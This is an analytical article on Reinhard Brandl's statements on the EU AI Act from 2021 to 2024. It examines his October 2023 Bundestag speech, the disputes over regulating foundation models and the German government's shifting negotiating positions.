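# Reinhard Brandl's statements on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

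## Brandl's role and the law under negotiation

Reinhard Brandl is a German politician of the Christian Social Union (CSU), a conservative party that stands for election only in Bavaria. He has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since 2009. The CSU and its larger sister party, the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), sit together there as the CDU/CSU group, which was the largest opposition group from December 2021 to the spring of 2025. Most of the negotiation over the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, took place in those years. Brandl followed the negotiation from the Bundestag's digital affairs committee, and his main statement on the Act is a plenary speech of 13 October 2023.

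Brandl is an engineer by training and took a doctorate in 2007 at the informatics faculty of the Technical University of Munich, according to the Bundestag's official biography. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), the verbatim record of an expert hearing on the AI Act in September 2022, lists him as a full member of the committee. So does the *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the Bundestag's minutes of a meeting five days after the political deal on the law.

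It is unclear when Brandl became the group's digital policy spokesman. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, introduced him with that title in a podcast for the 2025 federal election, but his official biography does not list the post. He may therefore not have held it throughout the negotiation. His tenure appears to have ended by May 2025, because Ralph Brinkhaus (2025), a former chairman of the group, lists in his CV of that month the corresponding post, now widened to cover state modernisation.

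Other members of the group also worked on the AI Act. Ronja Kemmer (2026) of the CDU states that she was *Obfrau*, the member who leads a group's work in a committee, from December 2021 to February 2025. Thomas Jarzombek, also of the CDU, questioned the government on the AI Act in the same committee. It is therefore easy to attribute a colleague's statement to Brandl by mistake.

### How the AI Act sorts artificial intelligence

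The AI Act is, roughly, product law. The duties of a company that wants to sell or use an AI system in the EU depend on what the system is for. This risk-based approach has four levels, and the more harm a use could do, the more the law requires.

- The Act bans a few uses outright. One is social scoring, where an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them worse in some unrelated matter.
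- High-risk systems may go on the market, but only under strict conditions. Software that decides who gets a university place is an example.
- Some uses carry a duty of openness. The provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.
- For everything else, such as a spam filter, the Act adds practically nothing.

The borders between these levels were political decisions, and some moved. A participant in a podcast by ZEVEDI (2024), a German research centre for digitalisation, pointed out that emotion recognition at work was first classed as high-risk and ended up on the list of bans. The bans are less absolute than short summaries suggest. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *AI Act der Europäischen Union* (2024) lists real-time biometric surveillance in public places, such as live face recognition, among the forbidden uses. In the committee in December 2023, a justice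 ministry official described the same rule as a ban in principle, with a few exceptions for serious crimes, subject to a judge's approval.

Most of the Act's obligations fall on providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them and put them on the market. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in a list annexed to the Act, which covers fields like education, hiring, credit and policing.

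Before selling such a system, the provider must set up a process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life. The provider must also check that the training data suit the purpose and look for bias in them. It must write technical documentation that lets an authority judge the system, build in automatic logging, give customers usable instructions, and design the system so that a human can oversee it and step in. The system must be appropriately accurate and secure against cyberattacks. It must then pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against all these requirements, which many providers may carry out themselves. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

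Experts at the September 2022 hearing disagreed about whether a single AI law should cover every industry. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI who spoke for the German AI industry association, argued that anything truly dangerous, from cars to nuclear power plants, already has its own rules. He said the AI Act would regulate one small component of these a second time, with a definition of AI so wide that it included pocket calculators. SMEs (small and medium-sized enterprises) would suffer most, he said, because they cannot work through hundreds of pages of rules. Michael Backes, who heads the CISPA research centre for information security, agreed that the definition was too wide but saw value in the law because companies and researchers would know what they were allowed to do.

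The calculator example was more a debating point than an argument, because a program that falls under the Act's wide definition faces heavy duties only if someone puts it to a high-risk use. Glauner's worry about double regulation has held up better. In January 2024, when the final text was nearly settled, an expert at a press briefing by the Science Media Center (2024) still thought the Act fit poorly with existing rules on medical devices, banking and insurance.

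### Models without a single use

Sorting by use works well for a program that does one thing, but badly for a foundation model, the term used in the 2023 debate for a large model that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. For example, a company might sell access to its language model to one customer who builds a tool for writing birthday cards and another who builds a tool for screening job applicants. The first use carries almost no duties and the second is high-risk, although the model is the same and the company that made it may not know about either use.

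It is hard to decide who should bear the duties. If they fall only on the firm that builds the applicant screener, that firm has to vouch for training data it has never seen. The maker of the model, if given the duties, would have to prepare for every high-risk use a customer might think of, including those that nobody ever builds.

Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German language-model company Aleph Alpha, spoke at the September 2022 hearing, two months before the release of ChatGPT. He said special rules for start-ups were of limited help to his firm because its customers and partners had to meet the full requirements and passed them on to their supplier. In December 2023 Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the economics ministry, said small companies that build high-risk products may be liable for them and so need information from whoever made the underlying model. Andrulis saw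 these links between companies as a reason for caution about regulation, while Brantner saw them as a reason to require model makers to share information. Both concerns were real, and much of the later argument about foundation models was about how to weigh them against each other.

The final Act has a different term, general-purpose AI model, for roughly the same thing, and it grades the duties of the makers.

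### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, presented its proposal for the law, *Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), on 21 April 2021. Brandl's group, the CDU/CSU, was then governing Germany with the Social Democrats (SPD) under Chancellor Angela Merkel. It remained in government for another seven and a half months, until a coalition of the SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP took over on 8 December 2021. An opponent from the far-right AfD used this against the group in October 2023, asking why it had not put its ideas into practice when it could, as the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) records. The question is fair, but its force is limited because in 2021 the member states had only begun to rework the text and the dispute over foundation models had not yet started.

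An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, and the directly elected European Parliament. Each first settles its own version, and the Council did so on 6 December 2022. It largely left generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, out of the law for the time being and wanted the Commission to study the effects and consult first. This account comes from the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion of 4 July 2023.

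OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the Council's decision. In its motion, the group called the program a turning point and wrote that it had reached 100 million users within a month (the usual estimate is two months). Large language models now dominated the public debate, and the Parliament decided not to wait for a study.

Parliament's version of 14 June 2023 contained a new Article 28b, which placed duties on the makers of foundation models regardless of how the models were used. They would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, and draw up documentation that would let companies further down the chain meet their own obligations. Makers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Until then, the draft law's duties had depended on how a system was used, but Article 28b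 attached some to the model itself. The two versions were therefore far apart on foundation models, which were widely discussed at the time.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission resolve such a gap in the trilogue, a closed negotiation in which they agree on a law's final text. In the committee meeting of 13 December 2023, Brandl asked Brantner who had negotiated for Germany in Brussels. Germany had not negotiated directly, because the country that holds the rotating Council presidency, at the time Spain, speaks for all member states. Brandl then asked whether Spain had checked back with the capitals during the talks. Brantner answered that the presidency obtains a mandate from the member states beforehand, negotiates on that basis, and consults them again afterwards. A government that wants something from a trilogue therefore needs allies to get it into the mandate. Much of Brandl's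 later criticism concerned Germany's attempt to do this with France and Italy, and the disagreements among German ministries.

The fifth and last trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and ended in a provisional political agreement. Tabea Rößner, the Green chair of the digital committee, described a 38-hour session. When her committee met five days later, the ministries did not yet have a complete written text. Judgements made that week, including Brandl's, were therefore based on partial information.

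The remaining steps went faster than the officials had feared. One of them had named early April as the Parliament's last chance before the European elections. The German justice ministry announced on 2 February 2024 that the member states had approved the text unanimously. The Parliament followed on 13 March, and the Council formally adopted the law on 21 May. The KI Bundesverband, the industry association for which Glauner had spoken, responded the same day with the statement *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024). It wrote that its members now largely knew which rules to expect, but that it was still undecided who would supervise them in Germany. The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages.

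### What an opposition member could do

As a member of the Bundestag, Brandl had no vote on the AI Act, because the government holds Germany's seat in the Council and the European Parliament has its own members. The Bundestag could not change the Act afterwards either, since an EU regulation applies directly in every member state. That leaves national lawmakers mostly with decisions about authorities and procedures. The government introduced a bill on these only in March 2026, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

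The Bundestag can influence a planned EU law indirectly. Under the German constitution it may state its opinion on the law, and the government has to take that opinion into account when it negotiates. An opinion needs a majority, and in September 2022 the three governing parties held 19 of the 34 seats in the digital committee, while the CDU/CSU group held nine. The opposition could put things on the agenda and make the government explain itself, but it could not give the government instructions.

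The most formal tool is the motion, a text by which a group asks the Bundestag to take a position or to call on the government to act. The CDU/CSU group tabled one on the AI Act in September 2022 and another on 4 July 2023. The plenary first debated the second motion on 13 October, for just under 70 minutes, and sent it to the committees. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) lists it on the digital committee's agenda for 15 November, a little over three weeks before the deal in Brussels. Such a slow process was almost useless for steering a trilogue, but it put the group's demands on record and led to a plenary debate in which Brandl could speak.

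Written questions are quicker and force the government to state its position in writing. In 2022 the group submitted a list of questions on the AI Act, and the government's reply is the Bundestag document *Vorhaben der Bundesregierung bei der Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The first question was about which ministry was in charge, a subject the group kept raising. Some of its members also wrote twice to the digital minister, Volker Wissing, with proposals for the negotiations.

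The committee also holds expert hearings and puts oral questions to ministries, but speaking time is short. On 13 December 2023, each group had two rounds of three minutes on the AI Act. Jarzombek used the first for the CDU/CSU, asking among other things whether makers of foundation models would have to hand trade secrets to the Commission. Brandl used the second and asked only about procedure and who had done what.

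These tools vary widely in how much they show about an individual member. The motion of July 2023 bears the names of the group's leaders, Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt, followed by "und Fraktion" ("and group"), and does not show who drafted which demand. Brandl belonged to the group and worked on the subject, so it is reasonable to assume that he supported the text in general, but quoting it as his would be a mistake.

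No statement by Brandl himself on the AI Act has been found from 2021 or 2022, so the group's papers are the only source for those years. He may still have commented on it, since he sat on the committee throughout the 2022 discussions and the group's motion does not name the members who wrote to Wissing. His earliest known statements are from his speech of 13 October 2023 and the committee meeting of 13 December. Between those dates, the trilogue went from open dispute to agreement.

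## The Bundestag speech of 13 October 2023

Brandl spoke second to last in the debate, after three colleagues from his group. Ronja Kemmer had presented the group's motion, and Thomas Jarzombek had called for computing centres, public contracts for start-ups and more federal money for AI. Brandl spoke about what AI policy should try to achieve and proposed no change to any article of the law.

### What Brandl said

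According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, Brandl began with the interns in his office, mostly students who draft letters and research topics for him. A year earlier they had mainly used Google, but now they typed his instructions word for word into ChatGPT. Ates Gürpinar of the Left Party called out that the speech sounded like it, too. Brandl said he had wondered whether to praise or scold the interns, since they were supposed to be learning to write. He decided to praise them, arguing that people who master these tools will do better on the labour market. He predicted that in a few years every job advertisement would ask for them, as it now asks for Word or Excel.

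Brandl said that AI was changing work in many industries and that the progress came from the United States. He said 73 percent of large language models were American, 15 percent were Chinese, and 12 percent came from the rest of the world, including Europe. He thought the real question was how to make more happen here, rather than how to regulate "the little that happens here" as completely and perfectly as possible.

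Brandl then said that regulation could help with this, but not the regulation Brussels was negotiating at the time. He did not reject AI regulation as such or ask the EU to drop the law. He also did not describe what a helpful regulation would look like.

Brandl said German AI companies did not know whether the law would apply to them or how much work its requirements and conformity assessments would cause. Above all, he said, they did not know what risks they would run if they failed to meet a requirement.

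After an FDP member interrupted him, Brandl complained that the government had disclosed no negotiating position. He then read out a passage from Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that Brantner, the Green state secretary, had just praised as a German success. In it, the company warned that many firms were holding back on innovation and that founding companies and investing were becoming less attractive. Brandl concluded that Europe was losing ground month by month and had no large language model with a substantial share of the world market. He called on the house to make sure that Europe played any role at all, rather than to regulate everything perfectly.

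### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Generative AI is changing many industries, and people who master it will do better at work.
2. Almost all large models come from the United States and China, and Europe is falling further behind.
3. Policy should therefore aim first at getting more AI developed in Europe.
4. The rules under negotiation leave German companies unsure whether the law covers them, what compliance will cost and what they risk.
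5. Companies in that position invest less and develop less.
6. The law as it stood in October 2023 therefore works against the aim.

Brandl gave too little support for the step to his third point. His interns were already getting the benefits of generative AI from an American product, which doesn't explain why Europe should build the models itself. Earlier in the debate, Kemmer had given European sovereignty as the reason. LEAM's *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* (2023), a feasibility study for a German AI computing centre, gives a more practical one. The large German companies interviewed for it wanted to adapt existing models rather than build their own, but often could not because they would have had to send sensitive data out of Europe.

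A second gap in Brandl's speech is the harm AI systems can do to people. He used the word "risks" once, and he meant legal and economic risks for companies. Earlier speakers had raised harms to people. Tabea Rößner of the Greens cited the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which, she said, AI wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and Parsa Marvi of the SPD spoke of disinformation and discrimination. Brandl did not respond to either of them. He had little time, and his group's motion accepted strict rules for systems that seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, so it would be unfair to conclude that he thought such harms unimportant. But because he considered only the burden on companies, he could not show how much burden would be too much.

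### What the 73 percent counts

Brandl gave no source for his percentages, but they match those in a motion by his parliamentary group, the CDU/CSU, which cites the LEAM study in a footnote. The study came from Large European AI Models (LEAM), an initiative of the KI Bundesverband, an industry association that wanted a publicly supported computing centre. The German economics ministry, then run by the Greens, had commissioned the study.

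The study covers 125 foundation models, taken from an existing dataset and supplemented with recent releases, and counts them by origin. All were published since 2017, the year that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Brandl spoke of language models, but the study also includes other foundation models, such as those for images. Each model counts once regardless of how many people use it, so the 73 percent is not a market share. The figures were also at least nine months old by the time of the speech, which is a long time in this field.

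The remaining 12 percent amounts to about 15 models. LEAM mentions Israeli, Russian and South Korean models alongside the European ones, and its charts include only one German model, Aleph Alpha's Luminous. Brandl correctly said that the 12 percent covered the rest of the world, but he also called it the little that happens "here", which makes Europe's share sound larger than it was.

Brandl's second premise, that Europe was behind, was right, although his number was a loose measure of the gap. Models from Germany and other EU countries tended to be smaller than American ones, and LEAM traced every major leap in the technology to the United States or China. A count weighted by size or use would probably have made Europe look worse.

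### Would the law regulate only the 12 percent?

This misdescribes the AI Act, which applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. OpenAI has to comply when it sells in Europe, just as Aleph Alpha does. Brandl's own group relied on this rule in its motion, which sought to limit the documentation duties for foundation models to very large developers. According to LEAM, most of the laboratories that could train such models were American.

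The figure is also a poor match for the burdens Brandl listed, because it covers makers of foundation models, whereas conformity assessments apply to high-risk systems. A German company that builds a high-risk system on an American model must put that system through the assessment, but is not counted in the 12 percent. The law therefore applies to more American firms and more German firms than his phrase suggests.

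A better version of his point is that the same duty weighs more on a small company. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), argued this at an expert hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023). Compliance costs are partly fixed, he said, so Google and Microsoft can bear them but small and medium-sized European companies cannot. He feared a market tailored to those two. American companies can also leave out Europe more easily than a European start-up can give up its home market. Hacker pointed out that Google's chatbot Bard was then available in 180 countries but not in the EU.

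Yet Hacker wanted some minimum standards for all foundation models, with most rules applying to high-risk uses. He also wanted companies along the chain to have a right to information from one another. One can share Brandl's worry about small firms and still want a law fairly close to the one under negotiation.

### Did uncertainty hold back investment?

Brandl's only evidence for this was the passage from Aleph Alpha. It comes from the *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, the written statement that the company's founder submitted for the May hearing. The CDU/CSU group had proposed Andrulis as an expert, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023). He had a stake in the outcome, because Article 28b would have put duties on his company's models.

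He could still be right, and he could report things that outsiders could not. He wrote that his customers were already anticipating the future rules in contract negotiations, which raised his costs before the law had taken effect. He also explained that the uncertainty might last because the drafts contained many undefined legal terms and left details to standards bodies and supervisors, so real clarity would come only years later from the European Court of Justice. But he gave no figures on lost investment and named no cancelled projects.

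Brandl's version also changes the meaning of the original, because it joins sentences from two separate bullet points. In one, Andrulis wrote that uncertainty made many firms hold back on innovation. In the other, he wrote that "this state" made starting companies and investing less attractive, referring to the additional resources that regulation would demand, in amounts that were partly hard to estimate. As a result, Brandl presented uncertainty as the reason investors stay away, whereas Andrulis had mainly meant cost.

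A quick deal would reduce uncertainty, but it would lower costs only if the law demanded less. Nine days before the speech, Berlinboxx's *Einigung im AI-Act* (2023) reported that the SME association BVMW and the digital industry association BVDW were pressing for a quick agreement on foundation models so that companies could plan their investments. They also warned against pushing responsibility onto companies further down the chain, so for them too few duties for model makers could also be a problem.

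Other figures suggest that regulation was not the main reason for Europe's lag. Michael Theurer, an FDP state secretary in the digital ministry, said in the same debate that private investment in AI in 2021 was 2.35 billion dollars in Germany and 47.4 billion in the United States. The Commission had proposed the AI Act only in April of that year. Andrulis himself traced the American lead to the rise of Silicon Valley decades earlier. By May 2023 his company had raised 28 million euros in total, which he said was three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI's funding.

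LEAM named three things that a country needs for large models: expertise, computing infrastructure and data. It called infrastructure the bottleneck. It also surveyed AI companies, 71 of which replied. Those that did not yet use foundation models, about two dozen, said what would have to change:

| Obstacle or missing condition | Share of these companies |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | about 58% |
| Open-source models | about 58% |
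| Availability of data | about 58% |
| Lack of computing infrastructure | 38% |
| Data protection hurdles | 33% |
| Lack of qualified staff | 25% |
| Lack of European models | 25% |

This is weak evidence about the AI Act, because the group is very small, the question was about using models rather than building them, and the study came out before the Parliament adopted Article 28b. Still, the legal obstacle on the list is data protection, and it ranks behind money, data and computing power. The AI Act could plausibly make catching up harder, especially for a small model maker, but nobody in the debate had measured by how much. Brandl gave the law a larger role in his speech than this evidence supports.

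### Objections in the chamber

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP interrupted Brandl just after he had listed what companies did not know. Funke-Kaiser agreed that Europe should aim for a larger market share instead of regulating its 12 percent. (Brandl's figure was not a market share, and it was not purely European.) He then asked whether Brandl had spoken to "your Commission President", Ursula von der Leyen of the CDU, who was responsible for the draft.

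Brandl did not say whether he had. He replied that his group was in very close contact with its colleagues in the European Parliament and that they thought exactly as it did. Rößner interjected that those colleagues had helped pass the regulation. Brandl answered that they had had to make compromises and that the German government's position in the trilogue was what mattered now. Rößner repeated that Brandl's own people had voted for the regulation.

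The question about von der Leyen was awkward, but it applied to only part of Brandl's complaint. The Commission had proposed the conformity assessments, but the Parliament had added the special duties for foundation models.

That is why Rößner's objection was stronger. Armand Zorn of the SPD had pointed out earlier in the debate that CDU and CSU members had voted for the European Parliament's position, although it contradicted their own parties' motion in the Bundestag. Brandl's reply is reasonable up to a point, since members can vote for a package without approving of every article in it. But if his colleagues in Brussels really thought exactly as he did, they had voted for a text that he considered unhelpful, and he did not say what they had got in return.

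Before Brandl spoke, Barbara Benkstein of the AfD asked about his group's years in government. Kemmer called out in reply that the AI Act was only now being negotiated. Brandl did not take up the question.

Brandl did not answer a related charge that Funke-Kaiser had raised, which bears more directly on his speech. Funke-Kaiser said that neither the national AI strategy of 2018 nor its 2020 update, both from governments led by the CDU/CSU, mentioned generative AI. OpenAI had presented its first GPT model in 2018 and its third in 2020. He considered it a fundamental mistake not to have made a German and European model the goal at the time. This criticism is easier to make in hindsight, and Jarzombek replied that the strategy had deliberately not listed individual technologies. But those years matter to the question of how to make more happen in Europe, and the gap in LEAM's figures largely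 opened up during them.

The last speaker, Tobias Bacherle of the Greens, had a different idea of the role Europe might play. At the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto that week, he had heard representatives of small countries say that they expected little from the United States but hoped for a lot from Europe, which they looked to for rules. Brandl measured Europe's weight by the models it builds and sells, and such hopes count for little by that measure.

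### Aleph Alpha and European models after the speech

On 6 November, 24 days after the speech, Aleph Alpha (2023) announced that it had raised more than 500 million dollars from seven new investors and its existing ones, more than fifteen times what it had raised by May. Brandl had quoted the company on investors' reluctance, but these investors committed themselves while the rules for foundation models were still undecided. One financing round does not prove that other start-ups had no trouble finding money, and Aleph Alpha was unusually prominent.

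After the trilogue ended, Aleph Alpha (2023) said on 12 December that it "moderately" welcomed the compromise. The company wrote that recent changes would probably prevent overregulation in some areas, but that many questions remained open and rules stricter than elsewhere would still be a disadvantage for Europe. Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024) reported that in January 2024 Andrulis warned, much as he had told the Bundestag eight months earlier, that the Act could divert founders' energy from innovation into compliance.

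The government's expert commission EFI (2024) supported Brandl's worry about Europe's position in its annual report of February 2024. It concluded from publications and patents that Germany and the EU were falling behind in AI while China and the United States dominated. The EU has since planned AI computing centres to address the shortage of computing power, which LEAM had called the bottleneck. A paper on language models outside English, published by the Austrian Parliament, describes these plans, which include five especially large "gigafactories". Such centres could help European developers whatever the AI Act requires of them.

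## Brandl's criticism of the German government's position

Brandl's sharpest criticism in his October speech was of the coalition government. He said his group had wanted to find out that day what position the government was taking in the trilogue, and had learned "nothing."

Brandl then said that Volker Wissing, the digital minister, had quite sensible views, at least in his newspaper interviews, but no say. He said that Marco Buschmann, the justice minister, and Robert Habeck, the economy minister, did have a say but kept silent. He asked Habeck, who was in the chamber, to make a government declaration, a formal statement to the Bundestag, on how Germany would deal with the coming "industrial revolution", a subject much broader than the AI Act.

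Brandl was wrong to claim that the debate had revealed nothing. But the government had left many questions open, especially on generative AI, and he could have made a strong case about that. He was more accurate about the ministers, although he underestimated Wissing.

### Who was in charge

The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records how Benjamin Brake, a department head in Wissing's digital ministry, explained the formal division of work to the digital committee on 15 November. The economy and justice ministries led on the AI Act, while the digital ministry handled the talks on AI in the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Brandl's account of who had a say matches this.

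In practice, responsibility for the negotiations was less clear. Franziska Brantner, Habeck's state secretary, told the plenary on 13 October that one could almost speak of a triple lead. In the same debate, Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU complained that her group had been trying for months to find out who was negotiating what in Brussels. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called out that it was obviously the digital ministry, and Ronja Kemmer called back that the economy ministry saw this differently.

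It is unclear whether Funke-Kaiser was right. Somebody had to speak for Germany when the member states discussed what Spain should say in the trilogue, but Brake did not mention such a role for his ministry. A coalition politician and a senior official gave such different answers within five weeks, which supports Schön's complaint.

Holger Becker of the SPD defended the arrangement. He said it was normal and even desirable for several ministries to contribute their expertise, and that agreement between them did not come automatically. Schön interjected that this was no excuse when the negotiation was almost over. Becker had a point, because the AI Act deals with product safety, fundamental rights and industrial policy, and no German ministry covers all of these. But Schön's objection was stronger, because the trilogue had started in June and a position that arrives after the others have made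 their compromises has much less influence.

Brandl's remark that Wissing had no say was too simple. German ministries have to agree on a common vote in the Council, and if they don't, Germany usually abstains. A ministry without the lead can therefore still block a decision. Brandl's contrast between a sensible minister and a silent one was also partly a contrast within one party, since Wissing and Buschmann both belonged to the FDP.

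On 18 October, according to the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 130. Sitzung* (2023), Brandl asked Wissing how many laws he had brought through the Bundestag as digital minister. He then asked whether a dispute between Wissing and Buschmann over posts and powers was holding up the German law on the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms. He did not mention the AI Act, although both ministers were there to answer questions.

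### What the government had said by 13 October

Three speakers stated the government's position on foundation models before Brandl spoke. Michael Theurer, a state secretary in Wissing's ministry, said the government wanted only self-regulation for them. Armand Zorn of the SPD repeated this and contrasted it with the European Parliament's plan to regulate the models themselves. Brantner, the most precise of the three, said the government wanted to regulate mainly the use of AI, according to risk, and to have "only binding self-regulation" for its development. She added that Germany was presenting this position in Brussels and wanted to avoid double regulation.

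When Brandl said he had learned nothing, Funke-Kaiser called out that this was false. He was right.

Brandl could have complained instead that the three statements were not fully consistent. Theurer spoke of self-regulation, Zorn of a *Selbstverpflichtung*, which usually means a voluntary commitment, and Brantner of binding self-regulation. The difference is large because an authority can do little about a broken voluntary promise. None of them explained who would write the rules, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored the rules. They also did not say how the line between development and use would apply to a company like OpenAI, which builds a model and sells ChatGPT, which runs on it.

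Schön came closer to this criticism. She dismissed Theurer's remarks on the law as three completely general sentences. She also pointed out that Theurer had said the points in her group's motion were guiding the government, although the coalition's other speakers had just attacked them. Tabea Rößner of the Greens, for instance, had welcomed the Parliament's decision to bring generative AI into the law. Brantner, also a Green, then defended a softer line for model developers. The coalition disagreed about substance as well as responsibilities, and Brandl missed this in his sketch of three ministers.

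### The declaration of December 2022

When Germany agreed to the Council's version of the law on 6 December 2022, it attached a declaration listing what it still wanted to improve. Theurer, Brantner and Tobias Bacherle of the Greens all referred to this declaration. Bacherle told the CDU/CSU that anyone could read in it what Germany wanted beyond the Council's text.

The declaration is good evidence against the claim that Germany had no known position. For example, it covered the use of face recognition on recordings after the event, which Germany did not want EU law to rule out. Brantner said the declaration also dealt with double regulation.

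The declaration is a poor answer on foundation models because Germany made it half a year before the Parliament adopted Article 28b and could not have addressed that proposal in it. The Council's text contained an approach to general-purpose AI systems, but by October 2023 the dispute was about whether to keep that approach or follow the Parliament.

When Brandl said that everything now depended on the position the German government took, Bacherle also interrupted to object that the Council had settled its position long ago. Brandl was right, though he exaggerated somewhat. The government explained in its written answers that the member states kept discussing possible compromises, sometimes at short notice, and that it might have to adjust its own position.

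### What the written answers left out

The fullest official account available on the day of the speech was the German federal government's reply of 25 August to more than 30 questions from the Left Party (Bundesregierung, 2023).

Some of the government's answers were clear. It did not consider foundation models high-risk systems, because they have no specific purpose and the risk-based approach classifies systems by purpose. It also rejected classifying all generative AI as high-risk. It supported an exemption for AI systems made purely for research, and it saw no reason to depart from the usual EU method of product supervision, in which authorities mostly check products once they are on the market.

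But about ten answers ended with the government still reviewing the matter or the ministries still coordinating. These included some of the most disputed questions of the trilogue:

- What should the law require of generative AI? The requirements had to be proportionate and workable for all the companies involved, and must not make developers in Europe hold back. The government was still considering what they should be.
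- Should providers have to disclose which copyrighted works they had used for training? The ministries had not agreed.
- Should emotion recognition count as high-risk, as the Council wanted, or should the law ban it? The ministries had not agreed on this either.

Petra Sitte of the Left Party, one of the members who had asked the questions, told the plenary on 13 October that the government's positions remained opaque. Schön called out that the government's replies had not been answers. Two opposition parties that wanted nearly opposite things from the law were therefore both complaining about secrecy, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as a CDU/CSU tactic.

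The government could reasonably keep private which compromises it would accept, since a negotiator who publishes them will probably have to accept them. But this does not explain why it had no public view on copyrighted training data ten weeks after the European Parliament had voted on the issue. It is also hard for the Bundestag to give a useful opinion without knowing what the government is arguing for.

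A second government reply, to the AfD, came too late for Brandl's speech. It is in the German government's *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, which the economy ministry sent on 25 October. Asked directly for its position on generative AI, the government wrote that the requirements for general-purpose AI should be predictable, proportionate and achievable, and that regulation should focus mainly on how AI is used. The AfD also asked in several ways what the government thought of Article 28b, but the government gave no opinion.

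The reply does not mention self-regulation, although Brantner, who worked in the ministry that sent the letter, had described it to the plenary as the government's position only twelve days earlier. The officials may have drafted the text before the debate, or the other ministries may not have wanted the phrase in writing. Either way, someone who relied on the written answers would have known less than someone who had listened to the debate. This supports Brandl's wider complaint about disclosure, but not his claim that he had heard nothing that day.

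### The committee in November

The digital committee returned to the AI Act on 8 November to discuss a motion by the Left Party. Brandl did not speak, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). Kemmer spoke for the CDU/CSU and rejected the Left's demand to treat all foundation models as high-risk, arguing, as the government did, that the risk depended on the use. She asked about the supervisory authorities, and Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, replied that the authorities already responsible for each sector should supervise AI. Christmann said, four weeks before the next trilogue, that many other questions had no final answer yet because the government was still coordinating.

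Brandl presented his group's motion on 15 November. He said there was a consensus that Europe needed regulation that enabled AI rather than smothering it, if it did not want to depend completely on foreign providers. He repeated the percentages from his October speech and said that where AI was developed was a long-term question of sovereignty. Turning to the negotiations, he said the world had changed again since the motion. He said he had gathered from the press that the government was resisting stricter regulation of foundation models and had joined forces with France.

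Brandl asked three things:

1. Where did the parties to the trilogue still disagree about foundation models?
2. How did the government want to regulate these models so that companies could continue to develop and run them in Europe?
3. Which other subjects were holding up the talks?

These questions were better than the ones in his speech because they were about the content of the law. He also no longer said that the government had no position. It is a little strange, though, that he cited the press for a policy Brantner had announced in the plenary a month earlier, in a debate in which he mentioned her by name.

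Christmann answered that the government wanted to separate the development of models from their use. For development, it wanted rules on transparency and some general information, and on this it partly agreed with the Parliament. The main duties of the AI Act would apply to use. She did not answer Brandl's question about other subjects or say how the government would make developers comply.

Joana Cotar, who belonged to no group, also pressed Christmann. She raised an accusation by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that Germany, France and others were sabotaging the talks over general-purpose AI to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha. Christmann denied the charge, replying that Germany wanted a quick agreement. But she added that it also wanted the best conditions for those who develop models in Europe, which came rather close to admitting the motive Bengio had alleged.

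The committee then recommended that the Bundestag reject the CDU/CSU motion. The coalition parties and the Left voted against it, and the AfD abstained.

In order of date, the government's statements on two of the open questions were:

| Date | Duties for makers of foundation models | Copyrighted training data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August, written answer | Under review, but the models are not high-risk as such | Ministries have not agreed |
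| 13 October, debate | Self-regulation, which Brantner calls binding | No position from the state secretaries |
| 25 October, written answer | Rules should apply mainly to use; no verdict on Article 28b | Disclosure is welcome if it is reasonable and technically feasible |
| 8 and 15 November, committee | Transparency rules for development, main duties for use | Copyright is a separate matter; transparency needs more discussion |

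### The paper with France and Italy

In a joint paper that became public a few days after the committee meeting, Germany, France and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct. Brantner had said almost exactly the same thing on 13 October.

Under the proposal, the law would require every developer of a foundation model to publish a model card, a document explaining how the model works, its capabilities and its limits. Developers would decide what to include based on their own best practices. A European body could help write guidelines and check whether developers followed them. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them later if developers systematically broke the codes, and only after studying what had gone wrong.

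A developer would therefore have had to tell its customers about known weaknesses, but no law would have specified which tests the model had to pass. The three governments argued that the risks lie in the use of AI, so the law should regulate that use rather than the technology itself. They also did not want to write untested rules for models that were changing every few months.

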